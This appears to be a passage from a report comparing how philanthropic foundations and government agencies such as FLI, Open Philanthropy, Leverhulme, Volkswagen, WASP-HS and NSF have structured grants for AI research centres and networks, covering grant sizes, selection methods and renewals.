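Open Philanthropy's verdict on the policy projects matters most for anyone thinking of funding a centre, since policy was the only subject on which FLI had invited centres. It is also one of the least certain. Open Philanthropy looked at these projects only briefly, said it had low confidence in its judgement and gave no detailed reasons. The advisers it names were technical, and a lawyer or political scientist might have judged the six differently. It mostly avoided naming projects, to protect their reputations, so a reader can't tell whether Bostrom's centre was among them.

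About eight of the 37 projects were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. If its grant added exactly those eight, it paid about $148,000 for each, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other budgets. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that FLI had been turning down decent research for lack of money, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a matching figure for the projects above the bar.

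The low budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. It had also become more worried that researchers would claim in their proposals to address AI safety but carry on with what they would have done anyway.

Open Philanthropy treated these as separate matters, but the first may well have encouraged the second. If a grant can't pay for a whole student, the project depends on people whom another grant already pays to do other work. The easiest way to deliver is then to find a safety angle in that work. Pressure for impact per dollar makes this worse, because a team that already has staff and equipment can bid less than a team that has to hire.

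Some of the effects may have come from outside the funded projects. NSF included language similar to FLI's in its own call after Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for it. An NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure the grant competition had played any part. If the letter led NSF to include the language, FLI got one of its better results for very little money.

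### The 2018 round

FLI seems to have drawn some of the same lessons. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), it said it would not fund applicants' usual research repackaged for the competition, and would not renew any such grant it made by mistake.

FLI also narrowed the subject to research relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, or can learn to. Other funders had entered the field by then, but FLI thought most of them were working on the near-term problems of existing systems. The programme no longer offered grants for centres.

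| | 2015 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | nearly 300 | 181 |
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
| Money awarded | about $7 million | $2 million |
| Advertised size of a project grant | $100,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Planned share for computer science | about 50% | about 70% (with related technical fields) |
| Centre grants | one, of $1.5 million | none on offer |

The 181 teams asked for $47 million in total, according to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). About one in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015. When so few teams succeed, much of the work that goes into a competition is done by applicants who get nothing for it, although FLI's short first stage would have reduced the time they lost.

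The ten grants ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. About a quarter of the money went to two governance projects: Dafoe's programme and a study by The Anh Han at Teesside University of what would make competitors in an AI race keep to safety agreements. All the money came from Musk's original gift, and the two rounds together account for about $8 million of that gift.

### Buterin's gift and the fellowships

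FLI became much richer in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI may have ended up with a different sum, because cryptocurrency prices can change a lot between a gift and a sale. The gift was unconditional. FLI put most of it into an endowment and used part of the rest for a multi-year, $25 million grants programme, which it announced that June.

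FLI no longer needed to raise much money before making grants. In 2024 it received $85,000 from individual and new donors and spent about $17 million, roughly half of it on grants, according to its *Finances* page for that year. The latest version of *Finances* lists $46.2 million in spending for 2025, including $26.7 million in grants, nearly four times the total for the 2015 competition.

From 2021 FLI spent some of the new money on fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on how to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. In 2024 it added a doctoral fellowship on AI governance in the US and China. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, the fellowship for technical PhD students lasts five years and covers tuition, fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK or Canada, and a $10,000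 fund for research expenses. The stipend alone can reach $200,000, more than the average research project received in 2015. The fellowship also lasts two years longer than any grant FLI offered that year, which gives a student time to finish a doctorate.

FLI has now paused the programme. On its *Fellowships* page, it announced that it would not accept applications in autumn 2026 because it was reassessing the programme's direction, and that it had no timeline to share. The pause covers all three fellowships: the technical PhD, the technical postdoc and the US-China governance PhD. Students who were counting on another November deadline have had to look elsewhere. FLI's endowment protects its income, but it can still be an unreliable funder because its plans can change.

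### The grant to Nya Dagbladet that FLI did not pay

In 2022 a foundation linked to *Nya Dagbladet*, a small Swedish online newspaper, asked FLI to support a media project. FLI liked the proposal and sent a letter of intent in August. It then looked more closely and found, among other things, that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI rejected the proposal in November and paid nothing. A Swedish website published the story in January 2023, and a few days later FLI published its own account, *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023).

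Critics pointed out that the letter had described a $100,000 grant as approved, while FLI insisted that it had only expressed an intention. This dispute made the affair worse, as did the fact that FLI president Max Tegmark's brother had written for the newspaper. FLI replied that he had done so unpaid and that the proposal contained no money for him.

The mistake happened because FLI told applicants it intended to fund them after vetting their proposals but before carrying out full due diligence. This order saves effort, because the funder investigates only the applicants it wants to support, but the funder may commit itself in writing before it knows whom it is dealing with. FLI said it would now ask earlier for more information about an organisation's staff and history, unless it already knew the organisation well or the applicant was "clearly unexceptionable", giving a major university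 as an example. An independent institute applying to FLI can therefore expect questions that a centre at Oxford could skip.

### The calls of 2024 to 2026

FLI's recent calls have a different focus from the research it funded in 2015. In July 2024 it announced 16 grants for research on how AI could help with specific problems facing humanity. The grants totalled $240,000, an average of $15,000 each, which is enough for a paper and perhaps some travel. FLI says it has also made 13 grants on how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

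In early 2025, FLI opened a call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, for projects that would inform and involve particular groups and the general public. Applicants first sent a letter of intent describing the project, its expected impact and their track record in 200 words each. FLI promised to tell them within three weeks whether it wanted a full proposal.

The next year FLI offered religious groups up to $1.5 million, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, through its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*. The winners came from most of the major world religions. Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration on Islamic principles for AI. A project at Wheaton College will develop a curriculum to teach pastors about the psychological and spiritual dangers of AI companions. A network of about 350 churches will set out what it thinks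 AI developers must never do.

These grants involve people outside universities far more than the 2015 centre did, and FLI let each religious group decide where its moral limits, or "red lines", should be. However, it required every applicant to propose some, so a group that had concluded AI needed none would have been ineligible. It also pointed applicants to its own position on AI so that they could check whether they agreed. Most of the projects are closer to teaching and campaigning than to research. In 2015 FLI paid researchers to work out policies for outsiders to adopt, whereas in 2026 it mostly paid outsiders to spread and develop a view that FLI already held. In transdisciplinary research, researchers and outsiders would have worked out the question together.

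### Did FLI fund another centre?

FLI invited universities to propose a centre in 2015 and does not appear to have done so again. The 2018 round had no category for one. Applicants to the religious call could start a new organisation, but with no more than $300,000 and only to educate and mobilise believers.

FLI has given core funding to research organisations outside universities, though. Its *2025 Grants* include general support for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which researches how to reduce the risks of AI and promotes its findings, and for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which is more of a professional association but also promotes research. The CARMA grant is effectively a centre grant, although FLI calls it general support. A non-profit called Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, rather than a host university, receives grants on CARMA's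 behalf as its fiscal sponsor.

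## How have other foundations structured their grants?

FLI's one centre grant gave two universities about £330,000 a year between them for three years. Other foundations have funded larger and longer-lived centres, as well as teams and networks that are less than full centres. Their grants differ most in who decides the research question, and when. The Leverhulme Trust let universities choose the topic but required a detailed bid before paying anything. The Volkswagen Foundation paid teams while they looked for a topic together. Sweden's Wallenberg foundations asked researchers to suggest themes, and Open Philanthropy chose a leader first, then negotiated the rest.

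### One large centre: Leverhulme in Cambridge

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in most subjects outside medicine, announced its centres scheme on 10 December 2014. It offered each centre up to £10 million over ten years. Applicants could choose their own topic, and the scheme was not specific to AI. But each UK university could lead only one bid, so much of the competition took place inside universities, before the trust received any bids.

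Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a university research manager, describes how this went at one university. Academics had a month and a half to write three pages, and ten groups did. A panel from several faculties had to pick one, which meant comparing unrelated subjects and guessing what the trust meant by "disruptive thinking". When the manager rang to ask, the trust's staff were surprised that anyone found the phrase unclear. The manager resented doing the trust's selection work, but thought the scheme had prompted ten collaborations, some of which might have formed anyway.

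Cambridge's bid for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was one of only four winning bids in the country, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. The philosopher Huw Price led the Cambridge hub, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Nick Bostrom led the spoke at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped develop the proposal at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and a Cambridge humanities centre helped bring the four universities together.

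The limit on bids probably encourages this structure. In a later round, a university leading one bid could join any number of others as a spoke (University of Oxford, *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*), so a philosopher whose own university was leading a chemistry bid could still take part in another university's bid.

The new centre divided its work into projects. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists six, including the value alignment problem (how to make AI pursue what people want), kinds of intelligence, and the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons. Separate projects suit a centre on several sites, because a spoke can work on one project without waiting for the rest. A director can also replace a project that is going badly without applying to the trust again.

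However, £10 million is a small sum for four universities and six projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to create about ten postdoctoral posts, fewer than two per project. Russell's share was about $1.5 million over the ten years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). That is a tenth of the grant, or $150,000 a year, which might pay for one postdoc and some travel. The Oxford spoke was the Future of Humanity Institute, which already existed. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would help the institute expand its own research.

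The process was also slow. The centre planned to fill most of its research posts from April 2017, 28 months after the trust had announced the scheme. FLI had planned to take just over seven months from call to payment, mostly to fund people who already had posts.

In return for the wait, researchers got an unusually long commitment. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important things the centre would do was let talented people expect lasting careers in the subject. The centre's structure has also proved fairly robust. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, but the Cambridge hub carried on and is now part of a larger institute at the university. It is harder to say what the £10 million achieved in research, because the trust encouraged its centres to raise other money at the same time.

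Under the 2018 rules, a centre had to spend at least three-quarters of its grant on research staff, a category that included doctoral students and replacement teaching. The trust paid no overheads, so the host had to provide the offices. The trust would review each centre partway through and would not normally give a second grant. It also refused to fund a centre that duplicated existing work on a similar scale. An AI centre could have passed this rough test of counterfactual impact easily in 2015, but would find it much harder now.

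The trust has never set a fixed mix of disciplines, but it has had trouble getting the mix it wants without telling applicants what to study. Many first-round proposals combined disciplines, but the trust thought they approached the topic mainly from the physical and life sciences, so in 2018 it hoped for more from the social sciences and humanities. Bournemouth University told its staff that by 2024 the trust was asking for bids "strongly led" by those subjects. The trust does not plan any such restriction for 2027.

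Each university can still lead only one bid, and universities now prepare well in advance. According to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, applicants had to submit an expression of interest by 8 October 2026 and full internal forms by 3 December. A panel will choose the university's bid in late January, before the scheme opens. Glasgow is taking about six months to choose a bid, and the trust will then allow about four months for the outline proposal. Anyone planning transdisciplinary research therefore has to find outside partners about a year before the trust's deadline, and will probably never be able to pay them.

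### Teams built in stages: the Volkswagen Foundation

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder that is independent of the carmaker, tried to solve this problem by paying teams to prepare their full proposals. It launched its programme in November 2017 for teams that combined the social sciences with engineering, which in practice included computer science. The foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future* reports that it awarded 48 planning grants of up to €150,000 each. The money was for recruiting team members, finding a common language, agreeing on a topic and writing the proposal. Up to five research groups could then apply together for as much as €1.5 million over four years. The foundation awarded 21 of these full grants.

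Researchers from different disciplines often have to work to find a common language. One of the funded teams, Explainable Intelligent Systems, brought together computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers at Saarland University and TU Dortmund to study how to explain decisions made with AI. If a loan is refused, a computer scientist might explain the decision by listing the inputs that affected it most, a lawyer might want a reason that the applicant could challenge in court, and a psychologist might ask whether the applicant understood the explanation. If the team doesn't notice these differences until its second year, its members may have spent the first year on separate projects.

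If every team received the maximum, the Volkswagen Foundation spent €7.2 million on planning and €31.5 million on research, so planning took nearly a fifth of the total. But the planning stage may have saved effort later. In the second round of full grants, the foundation approved 8 of 17 proposals, for about €12 million, and the teams had probably been paid to write them. By comparison, only about one in eight applicants to FLI's 2015 competition succeeded.

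The eight projects varied in how closely they fitted the programme. Requiring a mix of disciplines is easier than checking that each one contributes to the research. AI FORA, led from Mainz, studied how governments use AI to decide who gets public services, which clearly needs both social scientists and engineers. Towards a Science of Curiosity studied how children explore their surroundings so that robots might learn in a similar way, a topic with a looser connection to the future of society. A third project, the Deliberation Laboratory, planned to build an AI system to improve arguments on social media, but the announcement lists its disciplines as social sciences, philosophy, sociology and linguistics, with no engineering science.

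Five of the eight teams had partners abroad, but nearly all the named participants worked at universities or research institutes. The planning stage would have been a natural time for AI FORA to ask benefit claimants and caseworkers what they wanted to know, but the foundation did not require this. It designed the stage to help academics understand one another. So the programme was interdisciplinary in the strict sense, although its timetable would have suited transdisciplinary research better than Leverhulme's would.

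The foundation has now completed the programme. It awarded 48 planning grants and only 21 full ones, so at least 27 teams with planning money did not get a full grant, assuming no team won two planning grants. The number of grants does not show whether the planning money led to better research, but the foundation could check how many of those teams still work together. If many do, €150,000 was a cheap way to start a collaboration, but if hardly any do, the money mostly paid for writing proposals.

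Even the successful teams had no organisation to keep them together after the grant. Five groups sharing €1.5 million over four years get an average of €75,000 a year each, which pays for roughly one researcher per group and no director or administrator whose job is to find the next grant. A funder that uses this design can drop weaker ideas early and support many subjects at once, but it shouldn't expect the teams to become institutions.

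### A national network: WASP-HS in Sweden

In Sweden, the main lasting institution is the programme itself, WASP-HS. It studies AI's effects on people and is the humanities and society counterpart of WASP, a large research programme on AI, autonomous systems and software. The Wallenberg Foundations (2019), a group of charities set up by one family, promised WASP-HS up to 660 million kronor (about $70 million at the time) over ten years. WASP had 3 billion kronor from the largest of these charities, so WASP-HS was promised at most a little over a fifth as much.

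The foundations planned to spend much of this on a graduate school for up to 70 doctoral students, at least ten new research teams and twelve visiting professors. Umeå University became the host largely because Virginia Dignum, a professor of social and ethical AI, already worked there. In an early round, 16 projects shared 96 million kronor, according to Linköping University's *WASP Humanities and Society*. That averages 6 million each, so at this stage the programme consisted largely of ordinary project grants, connected by a graduate school.

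The programme then moved to larger groups. In October 2024 it invited researchers to suggest themes for national clusters and to look for partners, as Stockholm University's *Invitation to Form and Suggest WASP-HS Research Clusters* (2024) explains. People outside the programme could take part if they had a strong research record in the area. In 2025 five clusters won just over 142 million kronor (about $15 million) for five years. Uppsala University's *Funding for research clusters in AI to understand AI’s societal impact* gives their subjects and leaders:

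- AI Futures of Culture and Memory, led by Uppsala University
- AI, Structural Change, and the Future of Work, also led by Uppsala
- AI, Power, and Politics, led by Umeå University
- The AI Welfare State, led by Södertörn University
- The Rule of AI, on regulation, led by Örebro University

The AI Welfare State is a research cluster that studies what can go wrong when welfare systems adopt AI, including fraud, breaches of privacy and dependence on foreign infrastructure. It received 25.7 million kronor from September 2025, according to Lund University. Södertörn coordinates it, Lund and Karlstad help to lead it, and four more universities take part. The grant pays for doctoral students, postdocs and guest researchers, according to Karlstad University's *Research cluster The AI Welfare State*. Split evenly, it would give each of the seven universities about 730,000 kronor a year, roughly enough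 for one junior researcher, so a cluster like this depends on professors whose universities already pay them.

A network spreads money and experience more widely than a single centre can. Örebro and Södertörn each lead a cluster, though neither would be an obvious favourite in a national contest for one large centre. A big university can still take part in every cluster, as Uppsala does by leading two and having researchers in the other three. The network also depends less on any one person. Dignum was a main reason for putting the programme in Umeå, but the sociologist Christofer Edling of Lund University now directs it, and Umeå still coordinates it, according to Umeå University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program*.

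Because WASP-HS is separate from WASP, its sociologists don't have to persuade engineers that their questions are worth funding, and they can criticise the systems engineers build. But the engineers have a much larger programme of their own and less reason to listen to the sociologists. The two programmes cooperate on doctoral training, and some clusters include computer scientists. The politics cluster, for instance, combines computer science with sociology, political science, philosophy and media studies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI, Power and Politics*.

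Anna Foka, who leads the culture cluster, plans to involve people outside universities through participatory methods and work with stakeholders. It's too early to tell how much say this will give museums or artists, because the clusters are only in their second year. Their funding runs until 2030, two years beyond the programme's original end.

### Leaders chosen first: Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has started its largest AI centres without an open competition. It had talked to Stuart Russell several times about supporting his work, and when it made AI risk a priority for 2016, it began discussing a new centre at Berkeley with him. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about. It also believed, based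 on its research into how new fields grow, that successful philanthropists very often fund new academic centres.

A negotiated grant lets the funder ask what would happen without it. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but competition was fierce and the decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy didn't wait. This is better evidence of counterfactual impact than an open call usually produces, although much of it came from Russell, who was seeking the grant.

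The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, but Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast that was easy to check, which few funders do. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

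No rule required a mix of disciplines, and the team had little. Of the eight researchers Open Philanthropy named, seven were computer scientists and one, Tom Griffiths, was a psychologist. None was a philosopher, though the possible topics included the structure of human values, trade-offs between people and the properties of an ideal system of values, subjects philosophers have long written about. Four of the eight, including Griffiths, worked at Berkeley, and the others worked at Cornell and Michigan.

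Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied, since it added $200,000 in 2019 for graduate students and postdocs and renewed the main grant in 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). A renewal is a useful sign that a grant went well, but here the funder was judging its own choice of leader.

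In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant ten times larger, $55 million over five years, for Georgetown University in Washington to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers. The director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy had asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains that his leadership was a substantial part of the case for the grant, and that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

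Matheny did leave, and by the time CSET announced its next big grant in 2021, its former head of data science, Dewey Murdick, was the director. Open Philanthropy gave $8 million that January and another $38.9 million in August, and CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 passed $100 million. The centre proved less dependent on its founder than the funder had feared, perhaps because the first grant was big enough to hire a full senior team, including several people who could have led the centre. Another member of the founding staff, Helen Toner, became interim director in September 2025. She had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, which shows how closely a funder and a centre can be connected when there is no open competition.

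CSET has more visible results than most of the other organisations here. According to its own announcement about its funding, it had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021 and had published over 120 reports. The White House, a Senate committee and the National Security Commission on AI had cited its research, and former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The citations do not show that the reports changed policy. The moves into government are stronger evidence, at least for the argument that centres train people governments need.

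Murdick told the student newspaper The Hoya, in *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, that the money freed staff to look for the problems that mattered most to agencies and Congress. In practice, then, CSET's agenda responds more to people outside the university than do the agendas of many centres that call themselves transdisciplinary. But these outsiders are mostly officials concerned with national security, and the grant did not require CSET to consult them or anyone else.

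A centre that grows this fast has to find a lot of money when the grant ends. In October 2024 the Hewlett Foundation, another US funder, gave CSET $275,000 for twelve months (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*, 2024). That is a fortieth of the average yearly amount from Open Philanthropy's first grant. CSET (2026) listed Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm as its donors of $1 million or more in 2025. Open Philanthropy was not on the list, although CSET may still have been spending its earlier grants that year.

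In March 2025 Open Philanthropy returned to a smaller grant size, recommending £4,251,555 over four years for a programme on technical AI governance within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). Technical governance means the technical analysis that rules depend on, such as how an inspector could verify what a company's computers are doing. The money supports postgraduates, postdocs and visiting academics. At just over £1 million a year, the grant is close to what Leverhulme gave its Cambridge centre before adjusting for inflation, but it funds one fairly narrow subject at one university. Because the programme joined an existing initiative, it did not have to build a new organisation first.

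### The terms side by side

| Grant | Sum | Length | Selection | Disciplines required | Universities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leverhulme centre, Cambridge | £10 million | 10 years | Open competition, one lead bid per university | Several, with no fixed mix | 4 |
| Volkswagen full grants | Up to €1.5 million each (21 grants) | Up to 4 years | Planning grants, then full proposals | Social sciences and engineering | Up to 5 groups per team |
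| WASP-HS clusters | SEK 142 million for five | 5 years | Researchers suggested themes before the awards | Humanities and social sciences, often with computer science | 7 in The AI Welfare State |
| CHAI, Berkeley | $5.6 million, then $12 million | 5 years, then 5 more | Negotiated with Russell | None | 3 |
| CSET, Georgetown | $55 million, then $46.9 million | 2019 to 2025 | Negotiated around Matheny | None | 1 |
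| Oxford AI governance programme | £4.25 million | 4 years | Negotiated | Technical work on governance | 1 |

An open competition should find people whom the funder doesn't already know, while a negotiation is faster and lets the funder adjust the plan. In 2015 and 2016, when few senior academics worked on the long-term risks of AI, both methods led to some of the same people. Bostrom won FLI's centre grant and led a spoke of the Leverhulme centre, and Russell received money from FLI, Leverhulme and Open Philanthropy. The field has far more researchers today, so a funder that relies on its own contacts is likely to miss more of them.

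Negotiated grants also depend more on the funder's judgement. One bad choice would have wasted a quarter of Leverhulme's first round, whereas Open Philanthropy risked up to $55 million on its single decision to fund Georgetown. Open Philanthropy openly accepted this risk, describing its approach as "hits-based", meaning that it expected many grants to fail and a few to do enough good to make up for them. A foundation that can afford only one centre has less reason to take that risk.

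None of these funders required grantees to involve anyone outside a university in choosing the research questions. CSET came closest to doing this, and Volkswagen came closest to paying for the time it takes.

### The grants of autumn 2026

Three announcements from September 2026 give people outside universities a larger role. The Carlsberg Foundation marked its 150th anniversary with 150 million Danish kroner (about €20 million) for three interdisciplinary centres, one of them on AI. Carlsbergfondet's *Thinking With Machines* (2026) describes the AI centre at Aarhus University, where three professors will lead computer scientists and humanities scholars in studying how generative AI changes human thinking.

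The centre plans to start with fieldwork in schools, design studios and laboratories, then build and test tools, and then produce design frameworks that different communities can use to shape their own future with AI. A teacher could influence the tools a good deal. But the professors have already chosen thinking as the subject, and a teacher might have been more worried about marking or her job.

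The Mellon Foundation, a large American funder of the arts and humanities, gave $1.3 million in 2023 to the Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI Network, which Emory University leads, and later gave it another $1.8 million. Emory's partners are Clark Atlanta University, Georgia Tech and a company, the DataedX Group, whose founder leads the network's work with community groups and city government. The second grant will pay for a communications strategy, more public events and a full-time project manager. Without a project manager, a network of four partners relies on professors to organise its meetings.

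According to Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026), the network regranted more than $150,000 of its first grant to community projects. One of them, with the Housing Justice League, produced datasets on unlawful evictions, which led to a collaboration with the Atlanta mayor's Housing Lab. This result is small but unusually concrete. All the community projects together cost about as much as one year of Russell's Leverhulme funding, which is very little compared with the cost of the centres above.

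Ten American foundations run Humanity AI together. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $10 million in grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The foundations have not decided in advance how many grants of each size they will make. The work must concern education, jobs and the economy, or the arts and humanities, and the people whom AI affects most must define the goals and drive the work rather than only be consulted. Where possible, the foundations will pay the money at the start, which helps small groups that can't cover salaries while they wait for an instalment.

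The call excludes projects that are only research. A university centre could not win a grant only to study how employers monitor staff with AI, but a charity run by warehouse workers could apply for a campaign on the same subject and use some of the money to hire the centre's researchers. The workers would then choose the research question, and they could hire someone else if the answers were not useful to them.

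## How have governments structured theirs?

Because a public agency spends taxpayers' money, it normally publishes its criteria, lets any eligible institution apply and asks panels of experts to compare the bids. It can rarely choose a centre and negotiate the budget privately, as Open Philanthropy did with Stuart Russell at Berkeley. A rejected university can check what the rules were, and the agency can't easily change them halfway through, the way FLI did in 2015 when it told finalists to ask for less.

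A public agency also answers to politicians, who have their own goals. According to NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, the US Congress passed an act in 2020 that called on the National Science Foundation (NSF) to lead investment in AI institutes, and the act's aim was innovation in areas such as health, farming and security. Research on AI's effects on society had to fit that aim. Legislatures also tend to vote money a year at a time, so an agency that promises five years of funding is partly guessing what future politicians will allow, whereas the Leverhulme Trust could promise ten years without outside approval.

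Governments often want universities to share the cost, but their rules differ. Britain's research councils usually pay 80% of a project's full cost and leave the university to find the rest. Australia expects universities and partners to contribute to its large centres. NSF barred applicants to its AI Institutes programme from volunteering their own money, so a rich university could not improve its bid by offering to pay for extra staff.

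### TRAILS and the American AI Institutes

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) came out of an NSF call posted in October 2021. In *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes Accelerating* (2021), NSF planned to spend $140 million on about seven institutes, each with $16 million to $20 million over four to five years. It fixed six themes in advance, including trustworthy AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, partly funded that theme.

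Bidders on trustworthy AI had to combine three subjects in one framework: what makes a system worthy of trust, how to build such systems, and the ethical and social values of the people they affect. Adding an ethicist to a computer science proposal would not have been enough. NSF also warned that it was unlikely to consider any institute without a plan for ambitious advances in foundational AI research, so a centre made up only of lawyers and sociologists would have had little chance. Such a centre could try the National Endowment for the Humanities, which has offered up to $750,000 for humanities centres on AI, according to University of Rochester's *Potential funding sources*. That is less than a twentieth of the funding for the smallest NSF institute.

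NSF cared about trust as a way to speed up the acceptance and adoption of AI. This is an awkward purpose for a research centre, because good research could slow adoption, for example if TRAILS found that people were right to distrust AI in bail hearings.

Selection was slow, with a planned start date of 1 June 2023, almost 20 months after the call. Preliminary proposals were due in January 2022 and full ones in May. NSF planned "reverse site visits", in which the finalists travel to the funder, for late November and December. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those weeks, so the finalists had written their plans before most of the public had talked to a chatbot.

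Hal Daumé III, the University of Maryland computer scientist who directs TRAILS, told Castillo (2023), in *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness*, that NSF had rejected an earlier Maryland bid and that he found the work too much to repeat the following year. He tried again when David Broniatowski of George Washington University suggested a joint bid with Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore. Their visit to NSF lasted four or five hours, with questions sent ahead. It let NSF see how well the team got on, which is sensible to test in a centre and hard to judge from a written proposal. Daumé thought NSF cared so much about this because it knew that parts of the plan would fail.

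The winners received $20 million over five years. Maryland leads, with George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell as partners. The award is a cooperative agreement, under which NSF stays involved in the work. NSF required each institute to have a managing director separate from its lead researcher, and an external advisory board. Applicants could not approach possible board members before they had won.

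On paper, TRAILS comes closer to the strict meaning of transdisciplinary than most foundation-funded centres. The University of Maryland (2023) announced that the team would work with affected communities, industry and the federal government on part of the research question itself, determining what trust in AI looks like. TRAILS's *On a Mission* lists partners outside universities, including a language museum, several technology companies and the DataedX Group, which is also a partner in Emory's network in Atlanta.

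The projects are more mixed. TRAILS spends some of its money on seed grants for its own researchers, small awards meant to help a team win larger ones elsewhere. In the fourth round, from August 2026, five projects shared just over $515,000 (Ventsias, 2026). In one, students and public health professionals will help design a certificate in responsible AI for public health. Another studies how local officials in Maryland and Washington put broad principles about AI into practice, though the officials seem to be research subjects rather than co-designers. A third tries to make drones safer in cities and, as described, involves only engineers.

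### What the federal budget did to TRAILS

TRAILS survived the cuts of 2025 and still had its $20 million award in August 2026. In April and May 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, ended 1,752 NSF grants, according to *NSF in June 2026* (Griffin, 2026). The administration also proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget to $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, almost the same as in 2024.

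But the institute's seed rounds have shrunk. The first gave over $1.5 million to eight projects, according to Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software. The third, in July 2025, gave just over $750,000 to seven. An institute with a fixed sum might well spend more on new projects at the start, when they have time to finish, so the decline may have nothing to do with politics.

TRAILS has also changed how it describes itself. *On a Mission* says TRAILS wants AI to be driven by ethics, human rights and input from "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". By July 2025, when UMIACS (2025), the Maryland computing institute, announced the third seed round, the aim was an AI practice that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. TRAILS has not explained the change. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost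 NSF funding* reports that the second Trump administration had barred NSF funding for work at odds with its agenda, including research on diversity, equity and inclusion. In 2021 NSF had strongly encouraged bidders to bring in under-represented groups. A feature that helped TRAILS win its award may therefore have become a risk to it two years later, less than halfway through the award's term.

Renewal will be the bigger test. NSF's original calls did not promise it, according to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026). An institute that wants a second term talks to its programme officer in its fourth year. It applies alongside its fourth annual review, and no later than the end of October in its fifth year. Outside experts then judge the proposal and may see the institute's past annual reports, and NSF takes about six months to decide. If TRAILS started on schedule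 and applied at the deadline, it would get its answer around the end of April 2028, a month before its five years ended. Its better researchers would probably have started looking for other jobs by then.

Other institutes have mostly done well. AI Institutes' *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO* lists three that NSF continued in 2025. In 2026, NSF renewed an optimisation institute led from Georgia Tech with $20 million. It also renewed a physics institute led by MIT, whose yearly funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million. Both institutes proposed new research problems for their second term instead of continuing with the same ones.

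NSF is known to have refused further funding to one institute, AI2ES, which is led by the University of Oklahoma and works on AI for weather and climate. It had received about $20 million over five years. Part of its work was making sure that forecasters would understand and trust AI's predictions, so it was closer to TRAILS than its subject suggests. Its director, Amy McGovern, told FedScoop that the decision "destroys AI2ES" and would stop seven universities from working together. She had a year to spend the remaining money. NSF did not give a clear reason, and said only that more awards were possible "subject to appropriations".

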